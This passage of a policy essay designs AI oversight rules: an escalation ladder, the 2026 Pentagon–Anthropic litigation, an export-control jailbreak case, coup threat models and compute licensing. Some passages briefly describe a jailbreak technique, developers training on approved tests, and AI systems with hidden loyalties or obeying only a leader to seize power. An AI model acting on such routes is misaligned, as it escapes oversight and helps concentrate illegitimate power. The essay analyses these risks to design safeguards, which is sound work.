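| 2. Warning | An approved test finds that the model could seriously help to cause a catastrophe, or a reportable safety incident occurs | File a repair plan within 14 days; meanwhile give the model no new users, tools or permissions | Have a second evaluator, chosen by lottery, check the finding within 21 days |
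| 3. Confirmed danger | The second evaluator agrees, or the repair plan is late | Switch off the dangerous function within 48 hours and finish repairs within 45 days | Re-test within 10 days of the repair deadline |
| 4. Failed repair | The re-test finds the same danger | Hand over a shutdown plan within 24 hours | Seek a halt within 3 days or publish reasons for not doing so; the reasons lapse after 30 days |

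If the second evaluator disagrees with the first, the regulator has 7 days to lift the limits or explain why they should stay. The regulator could also move a developer up one step based on other evidence, after notice and a hearing. As with banks, it could not use that power to move a developer to the top step.

A developer that waited until every deadline would reach the fourth step 76 days after the first warning, and the regulator could take another 3 days to seek a halt. That total of more than eleven weeks is a long time in AI, but the dangerous function would have been off since day 23 at the latest, and the model could not have gained users in the meantime.

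### How to game it

A developer's simplest trick is to release a slightly changed model under a new name on day 20 and argue that the clock restarts. The law can stop this by applying the original clock to the model's successors, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would.

A developer can also report fewer incidents by not looking for them. Suppose two companies each have five incidents a year. One monitors its models well and notices 90 per cent of them, so it reports 4.5 on average and spends much of the year under restrictions. The other notices 20 per cent, reports one on average, and appears safer. To avoid rewarding the careless company, the ladder could treat an incident that outsiders discover as more serious than one the developer reports itself, and require a minimum standard of monitoring. Developers might also train their models on the approved tests, so evaluators would need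 some tests that the companies have never seen.

Officials can game the ladder as well. A regulator friendly to the industry could approve no tests, so the test trigger would never fire. Thrift regulators did something similar when they lowered the capital minimum instead of enforcing it. A legislature could require the regulator to approve at least one test for each listed danger by a set date. If the regulator missed that date, an outside scientific body's tests would apply automatically.

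A hostile regulator could keep ordering tests until one wrongly flagged a safe model. If each test has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, a developer that faces 5 tests a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one, and a developer that faces 50 has a 64 per cent chance. The second evaluator would probably clear the model, but by then the company might have lost four weeks of new customers to its rivals. Every trigger would have worked as the law intended, and the official could truthfully say that the rules left no choice. A published schedule that gives developers of similar size the same number of tests would prevent most of this abuse, and companies could check whether officials had kept to it.

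## Limits and appeals that prevent political misuse

A company can tell from a published testing schedule when officials have singled it out, but it still needs somebody with the power to stop them. Since *Slaughter*, few agency heads can refuse a president and keep their jobs, so companies have to rely more on courts and procedures for protection. Two early tests came in 2026, when the US government used laws written for other purposes against Anthropic.

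### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, because it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and thought existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin found most of the facts undisputed.

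On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or disrupt military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no business working with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off access the same day, based only on the posts. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March.

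Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, gave the government's reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law's and could alter or disable its model during a war. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

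The Pentagon had a serious argument that a military cannot plan around a supplier that might withdraw a tool when soldiers depend on it, and that nobody elected Anthropic to decide which lawful operations go ahead. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, defends the designation on roughly these grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer thinks a company may criticise the Pentagon and refuse its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

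But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Instead, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal work and from every military contractor, even for business unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that this would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

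### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, and each led to a different court. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation made under a 2010 law. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and broken the statute. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and an open argument about contract terms is not covert.

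She also found no basis for the main fear in the memo. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses it, change it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

The timing made the stated reasons for the designation look like a pretext. Michael wrote the memo on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the conclusion it was supposed to support. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

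On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This designation rested on a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He reasoned that even if an installed model is fixed, the Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. He found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, rather than for its views on AI regulation.

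Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage". Otherwise, she warned, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept whatever the Secretary demanded or risk the same label.

Differences between the statutes explain part of the judges' disagreement. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, before the ruling, the government had told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the judges also disagreed about motive. Katsas's explanation fits the decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, but not why Hegseth would forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. That ban looks much more like punishment.

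According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

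### Two models offline in June

The second case began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

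The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws had already alarmed officials and business leaders. If somebody could unlock similar abilities in Fable 5, which was on general sale, foreign hackers could too. An official who believed this had good reason to act before the technique spread.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It added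 that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the flaw as minor. Its last argument is weaker than it looks, because if every safeguard can fail, a government has more reason to worry about the most capable models. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without the evidence, which is a good reason to make officials put that evidence in writing. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

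OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and a second company called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The Treasury's plan for an independent regulator with input from industry followed complaints from Silicon Valley leaders about such improvised interventions.

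### Pressure without an order

Anthropic could have challenged the June directive in court, but a developer that changes a model because an official asked has no order to appeal. The developer also may not want to annoy an official whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that she then met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated technical breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

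All nine justices agreed that the NRA could sue. They held that, if its allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by coercing companies she regulated into punishing a group for its views. Officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like, but they may not use their powers over a third party to silence it. The Court did not decide whether the bargain had taken place. In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. After seven years of litigation, the NRA had helped establish an important principle but recovered nothing from her.

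Some of the insurance policies at issue were illegal in New York, and insurers paid millions of dollars in penalties over them. Genuine violations make such pressure hard to prove. A regulator with a long rulebook can usually find one, then enforce the rule or ignore it depending on whether the company does an unrelated favour. An AI regulator could similarly offer to overlook a cloud provider's violations if it stops renting computers to a disfavoured developer.

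The law could require officials to put any request to delay or change a model in writing within a day, and let the developer appeal the request as if it were an order. Officials would then have fewer frank conversations with engineers. To limit that loss, the rule should exempt questions and technical advice.

### A regulator worth seizing

Officials can do a good deal of harm by punishing one company, but someone might gain much more power through a regulator that controls access to the strongest models. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could help someone seize a country. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle.

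Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company might replace staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army or the government later adopts. Or a small group might get sole access to abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, that nobody else could match.

An oversight body could contribute to each of these. If it holds copies of models for testing, a president who controls it might use them for other purposes. If it can veto releases, it might block every developer except one friendly company, leaving that company with the strongest system. An army might also trust a model with a hidden loyalty because the body had certified it as safe.

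The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes how a government might use AI to search all the data it lawfully holds for crimes, find thousands that nobody had noticed, and prosecute only its opponents. The essay proposes that Congress prohibit AI in sensitive work, such as criminal investigations and domestic military operations, until it has approved each system by name. Approval would be slow, and Congress might reject useful systems out of partisanship. But the requirement would check the government's own use of AI, which a regulator of private developers would not cover.

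This is a forecast. Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on governments handing AI systems work that people could still refuse to do. The precautions are simple enough to take anyway. Testers can examine a model on the developer's computers or at a guarded site, without taking a copy. Two people from separate offices can approve each session, and a log can record what the testers asked the model to do. The same rules should apply to models built for the government itself.

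A weak regulator does not remove the danger either. A developer's executives have sole access to their strongest model before its release, and Davidson and colleagues count company leaders among the people who might misuse it. Hegseth made a version of this argument when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. By contrast, Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* puts more trust in companies than in any administration. Yet the post warns that a government with no say over AI will eventually rush to take full control. It therefore recommends giving officials some control, but not too much.

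Governments have armies and prisons, so a government with sole control of the strongest AI is probably more frightening than a company with the same control. But voters can remove a government, at least until it stops them, and they can't remove a company's board. Both worries are reasons to spread access. If the developer, the regulator and people from both main parties in the legislature all know what the strongest models can do, none of them can easily keep a dangerous ability secret from the rest.

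### Who notices misuse

A legislature cannot watch every decision its agencies make. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways to oversee agencies despite this in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In police-patrol oversight, legislators themselves check a sample of an agency's work for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they write rules that let affected people see what an agency is doing and complain to a court or to Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire-alarm oversight because patrols waste time on decisions nobody minds, while complaints bring in the cases that voters care about and let legislators get credit for solving them.

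Alarms should work well when an AI regulator wrongly blocks a model, because the developer knows at once, loses money every day the block lasts and can afford lawyers. In the Pentagon case, dozens of organisations and former officials filed briefs.

Appeals work badly when a regulator does a company a favour. A developer whose dangerous model is approved will not complain, and the people the model might hurt don't know about the danger. Competitors have a motive to complain but cannot see the test results. Appeals also fail when a company decides it must stay silent to get its next approval.

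To detect improper favours, an inspector who does not report to the regulator's head could reopen a random sample of closed cases each year, including approvals and decisions not to act. If, hypothetically, 5 of a regulator's 95 model approvals in a year were improper, a random sample of 20 approvals would have about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. Recognising an improper approval would still require people who understand the tests.

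### What each limit costs in time

Written criteria take months to draft but don't delay individual cases afterward. The two Anthropic rulings show how much they can matter. The Secretary acted against the company under two laws on the same day, and Anthropic won under the law that says "adversary" and lost under the one that says "any person". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key words when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. An AI statute could avoid this dispute by listing the dangers that justify a block and stating that a company's opinions, customers and contract terms never do. A narrow list will miss some new danger, so the regulator needs a quick way to propose additions.

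Officials should write a statement of reasons before they act, and courts should hold them to it afterwards. A short statement might take a few hours, and a full one a few days. In the California case, the government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later it had dropped that claim and was warning about future updates instead. Some evidence has to stay secret, but a judge and a few company lawyers with security clearance can still read it.

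Giving a company notice and a chance to reply might add two days to the process. Even a short written exchange would have helped in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon's memo relied on a mistake about Claude that Anthropic's engineers could have corrected in an afternoon. The government claimed urgency, yet it had just given the company a three-day ultimatum and was allowing itself up to six months to stop using Claude. A company that is warned might rush out a release or delete records, but a temporary freeze on both would deal with that risk.

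According to Katsas, skipping advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic replied later and the Secretary rejected its arguments. Lin refused to presume that an earlier reply would have changed nothing. Her approach gives officials a better incentive, because an agency loses nothing by skipping a hearing if it can hold one afterwards and reject whatever it hears. A statute could make an order lapse automatically when officials skip a required step without a real emergency.

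Separating investigators from judges prevents whoever builds a case from also deciding it. The Pentagon's rules called for its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while he was still negotiating with the company he was assessing. His office said that reorganisations had given it the job, and it may well have had more AI expertise. A second reader might need two or three days to master a technical file, and a small regulator may struggle to find someone who did not work on the first assessment.

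A ban on retaliation adds no delay before an order, but a company that invokes it has to prove an official's motive. Courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive even with his public posts as evidence, which shows how uncertain that proof is. Lin first asked whether Anthropic had shown enough to suggest retaliation, and then required the government to rebut it. A statute could adopt the same two steps and let suspicious facts, such as skipped procedures or a decision announced before the investigation, count towards the first. The ban also has to cover other agencies acting at the regulator's request, or officials could ask one of them to punish the company.

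Overly strict limits on sharing information can be dangerous. A regulator that learns of a hacking technique has only hours to warn the people who defend hospitals and power stations. The law could allow such warnings, require a log of what was shared and with whom, and forbid recipients from using the information for tax, immigration or unrelated criminal cases. A regulator would sometimes have to ignore evidence of a real offence so that companies report candidly.

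When an order expires, officials must justify the restriction again to keep it, so the company doesn't have to prove that it should end. Lin noted that the Pentagon's designation was permanent. Very short deadlines take up staff time, and a dangerous model could return to the market because someone missed a filing date. Officials can also renew the same order indefinitely, so a second renewal should require new evidence or a judge's consent.

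An appeal has to be fast to be of much use in an industry where a new model can be out of date within months. Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post. The D.C. Circuit, even on an accelerated schedule, took 200 days from Anthropic's filing to reach a decision and left the designation in force throughout. In April, it explained that it would not lightly interfere with military decisions during a war when the harm was a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

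A deadline for the court would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a judge who must rule in five days and knows little about AI will probably defer to the government. The statute should also give the judge a technical adviser from outside the regulator and require the government to show that its evidence meets the written criteria. Judges would be right to defer to the government more on battlefield questions than on whether a consumer product can help someone make a weapon.

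### Blocking first or asking a court first

Anthropic's draft bill would make the government persuade a court before blocking a model, while Ted Lieu's would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown immediately. The better approach depends on how often the regulator is wrong, which may be surprisingly often even if everyone is honest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 100 models and 2 are dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. On average it flags

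2 × 0.90 = 1.8 dangerous models and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 safe ones.

Almost three-quarters of the flagged models are safe, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. An official could truthfully say that the test is 90 per cent accurate at finding dangerous models, even though most of the blocks would be mistakes.

Suppose one rule requires a court to approve a block first, which takes 10 days, and another lets the regulator block at once, with a court reviewing the decision within 5 days. For simplicity, assume the court always reaches the right answer. The table leaves out the 0.2 dangerous models that the test misses, since neither rule would stop them.

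| Rule | Days that dangerous models stay in use | Days that safe models are off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Court approval first, taking 10 days | 1.8 × 10 = 18 | 0 |
| Immediate block, review within 5 days | 0 | 4.9 × 5 = 24.5 |
| Immediate block, review after 45 days | 0 | 4.9 × 45 = 220.5 |

Blocking a model at once, with a five-day review, is better if a day's use of a dangerous model does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as losing a safe one for a day (24.5 ÷ 18). That is almost certainly true of a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, but probably not of one that sometimes gives bad legal advice. If the review comes only after 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, the threshold rises to about 12 times. Faster review therefore strengthens the case for emergency powers, as would a more accurate test. If the test wrongly flagged only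 1 per cent of safe models, the threshold with a five-day review would fall to about 0.3 times.

Courts also make mistakes. Suppose the review is a second test with the same error rates as the first, and the two tests' errors are independent. It would clear all but about 0.25 of the 4.9 safe models that were blocked. It would also release 0.18 of the 1.8 blocked dangerous models, nearly doubling the number of dangerous models on the market from 0.2 to 0.38. If a wrongly released model could kill thousands of people, the judge should want more than one clean result before lifting the block.

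Counting days also assumes that a late block still works. It would not work against a release of model weights or an attack in progress, so the regulator should be able to stop either immediately. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the regulator might instead switch off just the suspect function while a court considers the rest. In June, that could have meant restricting Fable 5's work on code, if Anthropic was able to, and leaving its other uses alone.

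A dishonest official would not keep to the 5 per cent error rate. Suppose one disfavoured developer releases ten safe models in a year and the regulator blocks three of them. With a fair test, the chance of three or more false alarms in ten is only about 1 per cent. That would not prove malice, since the developer's models might share some harmless feature that confuses the test, but it would justify asking the regulator for an explanation. A judge could detect this pattern only if the regulator had published every block and the result of every review.

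## Licensing computing power without creating a single point of control

A compute licensing authority would decide whether training may begin, so it would act earlier than a regulator that blocks a finished model after the developer already has a copy.

Compute is easier to regulate than data and algorithms, which people can copy over the internet. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. A government can count the chips as they leave the factory and needs the cooperation of only a handful of firms.

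That also makes the authority dangerous. A company that loses a government contract can look for other customers, but a developer that can't get compute can't build a frontier model, so whoever controls the licence decides who can compete. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a central authority would concentrate control over computing, which is fairly widely distributed today. Companies might try to turn the authority against their rivals. Spies would want its records of who owns which chips, and a hacker who got into a remote off switch could shut down an industry.

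### What the threshold measures

A threshold in arithmetic operations translates into a number of chips. Take a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. In 90 days it performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, therefore takes about 32,000 chips. If each costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws 45 megawatts, enough for the electricity company to notice. A developer willing to take a year could do the same work with about 7,900 chips, so the law should count operations over the whole run rather than chips in a building.

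A fixed threshold becomes less useful over time because it can come to cover more companies while missing models as dangerous as the ones it was written for. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $35 million after four years, and much smaller companies that can afford it will need a licence. If better algorithms also halve the operations needed for a given ability every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, or about 4,000 of the same chips for 90 days, and its developer will need no licence.

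Costs are falling quickly, though the real rates are uncertain. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure reflects cheaper chips as well as better models, so it does not show how fast the computing power needed for training is shrinking.

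A training threshold also excludes the compute a model uses after training to work on a problem. In November 2026, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The compute used in that run would not count towards a training limit.

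Officials would do better to use the computing threshold to choose which developers to examine, and to test the models themselves to judge how dangerous they are. The law should also allow the threshold to be lowered, which the FRONTIER Act forbids. To keep a hostile authority from using that power freely, Congress could allow only one reduction a year, of no more than half, and require published evidence and time for Congress to reject it.

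### A licence from application to suspension

Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 64,000 rented chips. The procedure and deadlines below are illustrative.

The developer states in its application how much compute it will use, where the chips are, how it will protect the model's weights and when it will test for dangerous abilities. It does not have to give information about its customers or its views. The authority has 5 days to list anything missing and 30 days to decide. Developers should be able to apply before they start paying for the chips, because leaving 64,000 chips idle at $2 per chip per hour costs $3.1 million a day, or over $90 million for the full 30 days.

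The licence comes with conditions, such as keeping the weights on secured machines, testing the model partway through training and reporting any plan to exceed the licensed amount of computing power by more than 10 per cent. An outsider should be able to check each condition without deciding whether the project is a good idea.

The data centre reports separately from the developer, because a developer that wanted to cheat would lie on its own forms. It names any customer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations in a quarter, about what 3,200 chips perform in 90 days. This lower threshold prevents a developer from avoiding notice by splitting a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five data centres. The report includes the customer's identity and chip-hours, which the data centre already records for billing, but not what the chips computed.

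Inspectors then compare the reports with physical evidence. The licensed chips should draw about 90 megawatts. If the meter shows 140, the extra 50 megawatts could power about 36,000 more chips, enough for a second, unlicensed run above the threshold.

Officials can easily hide a political decision by letting a licence run out. Ordinary American administrative law already addresses this by keeping a licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides on renewal, if the holder applied on time. Agencies must usually also give written notice and a chance to comply before they suspend a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

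Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a suspended training run can resume from the latest one. Even a short suspension is still a serious penalty, because the developer pays for idle chips and loses time to competitors.

### What officials did with chip export licences

The United States has required licences for exporting its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Officials have wide discretion over these licences and have often changed course.

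In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling China two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308, citing national security. In July it agreed to let the sales resume, and in August Trump confirmed that the companies would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from those sales. According to the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), he had wanted 20 per cent and credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with talking him down. The lower rate would save Nvidia $50 million on $1 billion of sales. A smaller company whose chief executive couldn't get a meeting with the president might have had to pay the full 20 per cent.

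Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the renewed sales to a trade agreement on rare earth magnets. An administration might decide in good faith that access to magnets was worth a modest security risk. But taking a share of the revenue does not reduce that risk, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it should refuse.

The payment also had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told the Associated Press that 15 per cent of sales revenue was plainly a tax. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and the company warned investors that any such demand might lead to litigation, Fortune (2025) reported. But a company that needs further licences from the government has little reason to bring a lawsuit itself.

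In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The rule followed on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau issues export licences for the Commerce Department, and its default had been to refuse applications to sell such chips to China. It would now consider each application individually if the exporter met certain conditions.

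Several of the conditions would suit a domestic licence. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must check the chips' performance. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. Buyers must screen their own customers, and the exporter must list remote users with links to eight places, including China and Russia.

But an exporter that meets every condition still has no right to a licence. The rule took effect on the day of publication, without public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual procedure. The Act also exempts export decisions from most of the usual law on court review of agency decisions. Defence and foreign policy may justify some of that freedom, but a domestic licensing law should not copy it.

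The licensing was also careless, even though officials had discretion over it. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes an investigation that found approved buyers with empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers.

### Smuggling and the defence bill

Other buyers got chips without permission. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported that some had reached universities on an American blacklist. Nvidia said it had cut off Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in 2025. Bloomberg found that the company had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At an assumed $40,000 each, that is almost 20,000 chips, well over half the number in the threshold example. The imports alone do not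 show where the chips ended up.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote users don't need to smuggle anything, so a licensing authority has to know who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

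Congress is trying to take back some of the discretion. Scott agreed that day to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes their terms. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

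The 30-day review gives Congress a say in each licence, which would make it harder for a president to trade one for a favour. It does not help a company that officials unfairly refuse. Nvidia also has influence in Congress, where in 2025 it successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

### Dividing control over the licence

Legislators could make a domestic licence much harder to abuse by listing the only grounds on which officials may refuse or suspend it. The list might include inadequate security for model weights, a false statement in the application or a failed test for a named danger. The law should also set any fee by a published formula, so that officials can't negotiate a price with each applicant.

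A duty to grant would go further by requiring the authority to license anyone who met the written conditions, as officials in many American states must do with gun permits. If the authority missed the deadline, the applicant could go ahead. But an applicant might meet every condition and still be plainly dangerous, perhaps because the drafters hadn't foreseen the danger. The authority could then ask a judge for a short delay while it proposed a new condition. An understaffed authority might also let risky runs proceed by missing deadlines, so the law should allow one extension, with published reasons.

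A suspension could require several parties to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three officials decide independently, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an unjustified suspension and a 90 per cent chance of supporting a necessary one.

| Who must agree | Chance of an unjustified suspension | Chance of a necessary suspension |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
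| Two of three | 2.8 per cent | 97.2 per cent |
| All three | 0.1 per cent | 72.9 per cent |

Requiring two of three officials to agree does better on both counts than relying on a single official, while requiring all three protects companies but misses more than a quarter of real dangers. The advantage of two of three disappears if two of the officials answer to the same president and always vote together, because those two then decide every case and the chances return to 10 and 90 per cent. After *Slaughter*, three heads of federal agencies would not count as three independent officials. A better panel might have the authority's head, a judge and someone the states choose.

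### Hardware that proves compliance

A licensing authority would be less dangerous if it could check a training run without seeing the developer's secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a second processor, called a guarantee processor, to each AI chip. This processor records what data the chip processed and how, and issues a receipt that others can verify. Other guarantee processors combine the receipts into a broader statement, such as the run's total number of operations. An inspector could then confirm that the run stayed within its licence without reading the training data or copying the model.

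The processor has to withstand tampering by its owner. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it could wipe its secret keys or permanently blow a fuse if someone tried to open it. But owners may be able to cheat without opening anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how an owner might mix unaltered chips with altered ones that exchange data without logging it. The proposal for guarantee processors also leaves open how to stop a developer from doing some of the computing elsewhere and importing the results disguised as training data.

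Simpler methods could come sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too little chip time was left for a forbidden run. A site with 50,000 chips has 4.5 million chip-days in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2.9 million. If the operator can prove that more than 1.6 million went to other work, it could not have completed the run there in those 90 days. The inspector would still have to check whether the operator had spread the run across several sites.

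Another method is to connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train one large model together. At the speed in the threshold example, one group would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, or 1/250 of the threshold.

Location checks can use a signal's travel time. A server in Singapore sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a round trip by cable takes at least 26 milliseconds. A faster reply shows that the chip is closer than Shenzhen, but a slower one doesn't prove that it is farther away, because the network may be congested. The check also can't reveal whether someone in Shenzhen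 is renting the chip remotely.

| Method | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customer checks and independent chip testing | Conditions of American export licences for the H200 |
| Software that tracks a customer's chips | Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require it for some cloud companies outside the United States |
| Compulsory location or inventory checks | In the Chip Security Act, not yet law |
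| Limiting the links between groups of chips | Proposed; probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Receipts from a guarantee processor | Research; a 2025 estimate gave under two years to design and test one version, which could then be retrofitted to existing chips |
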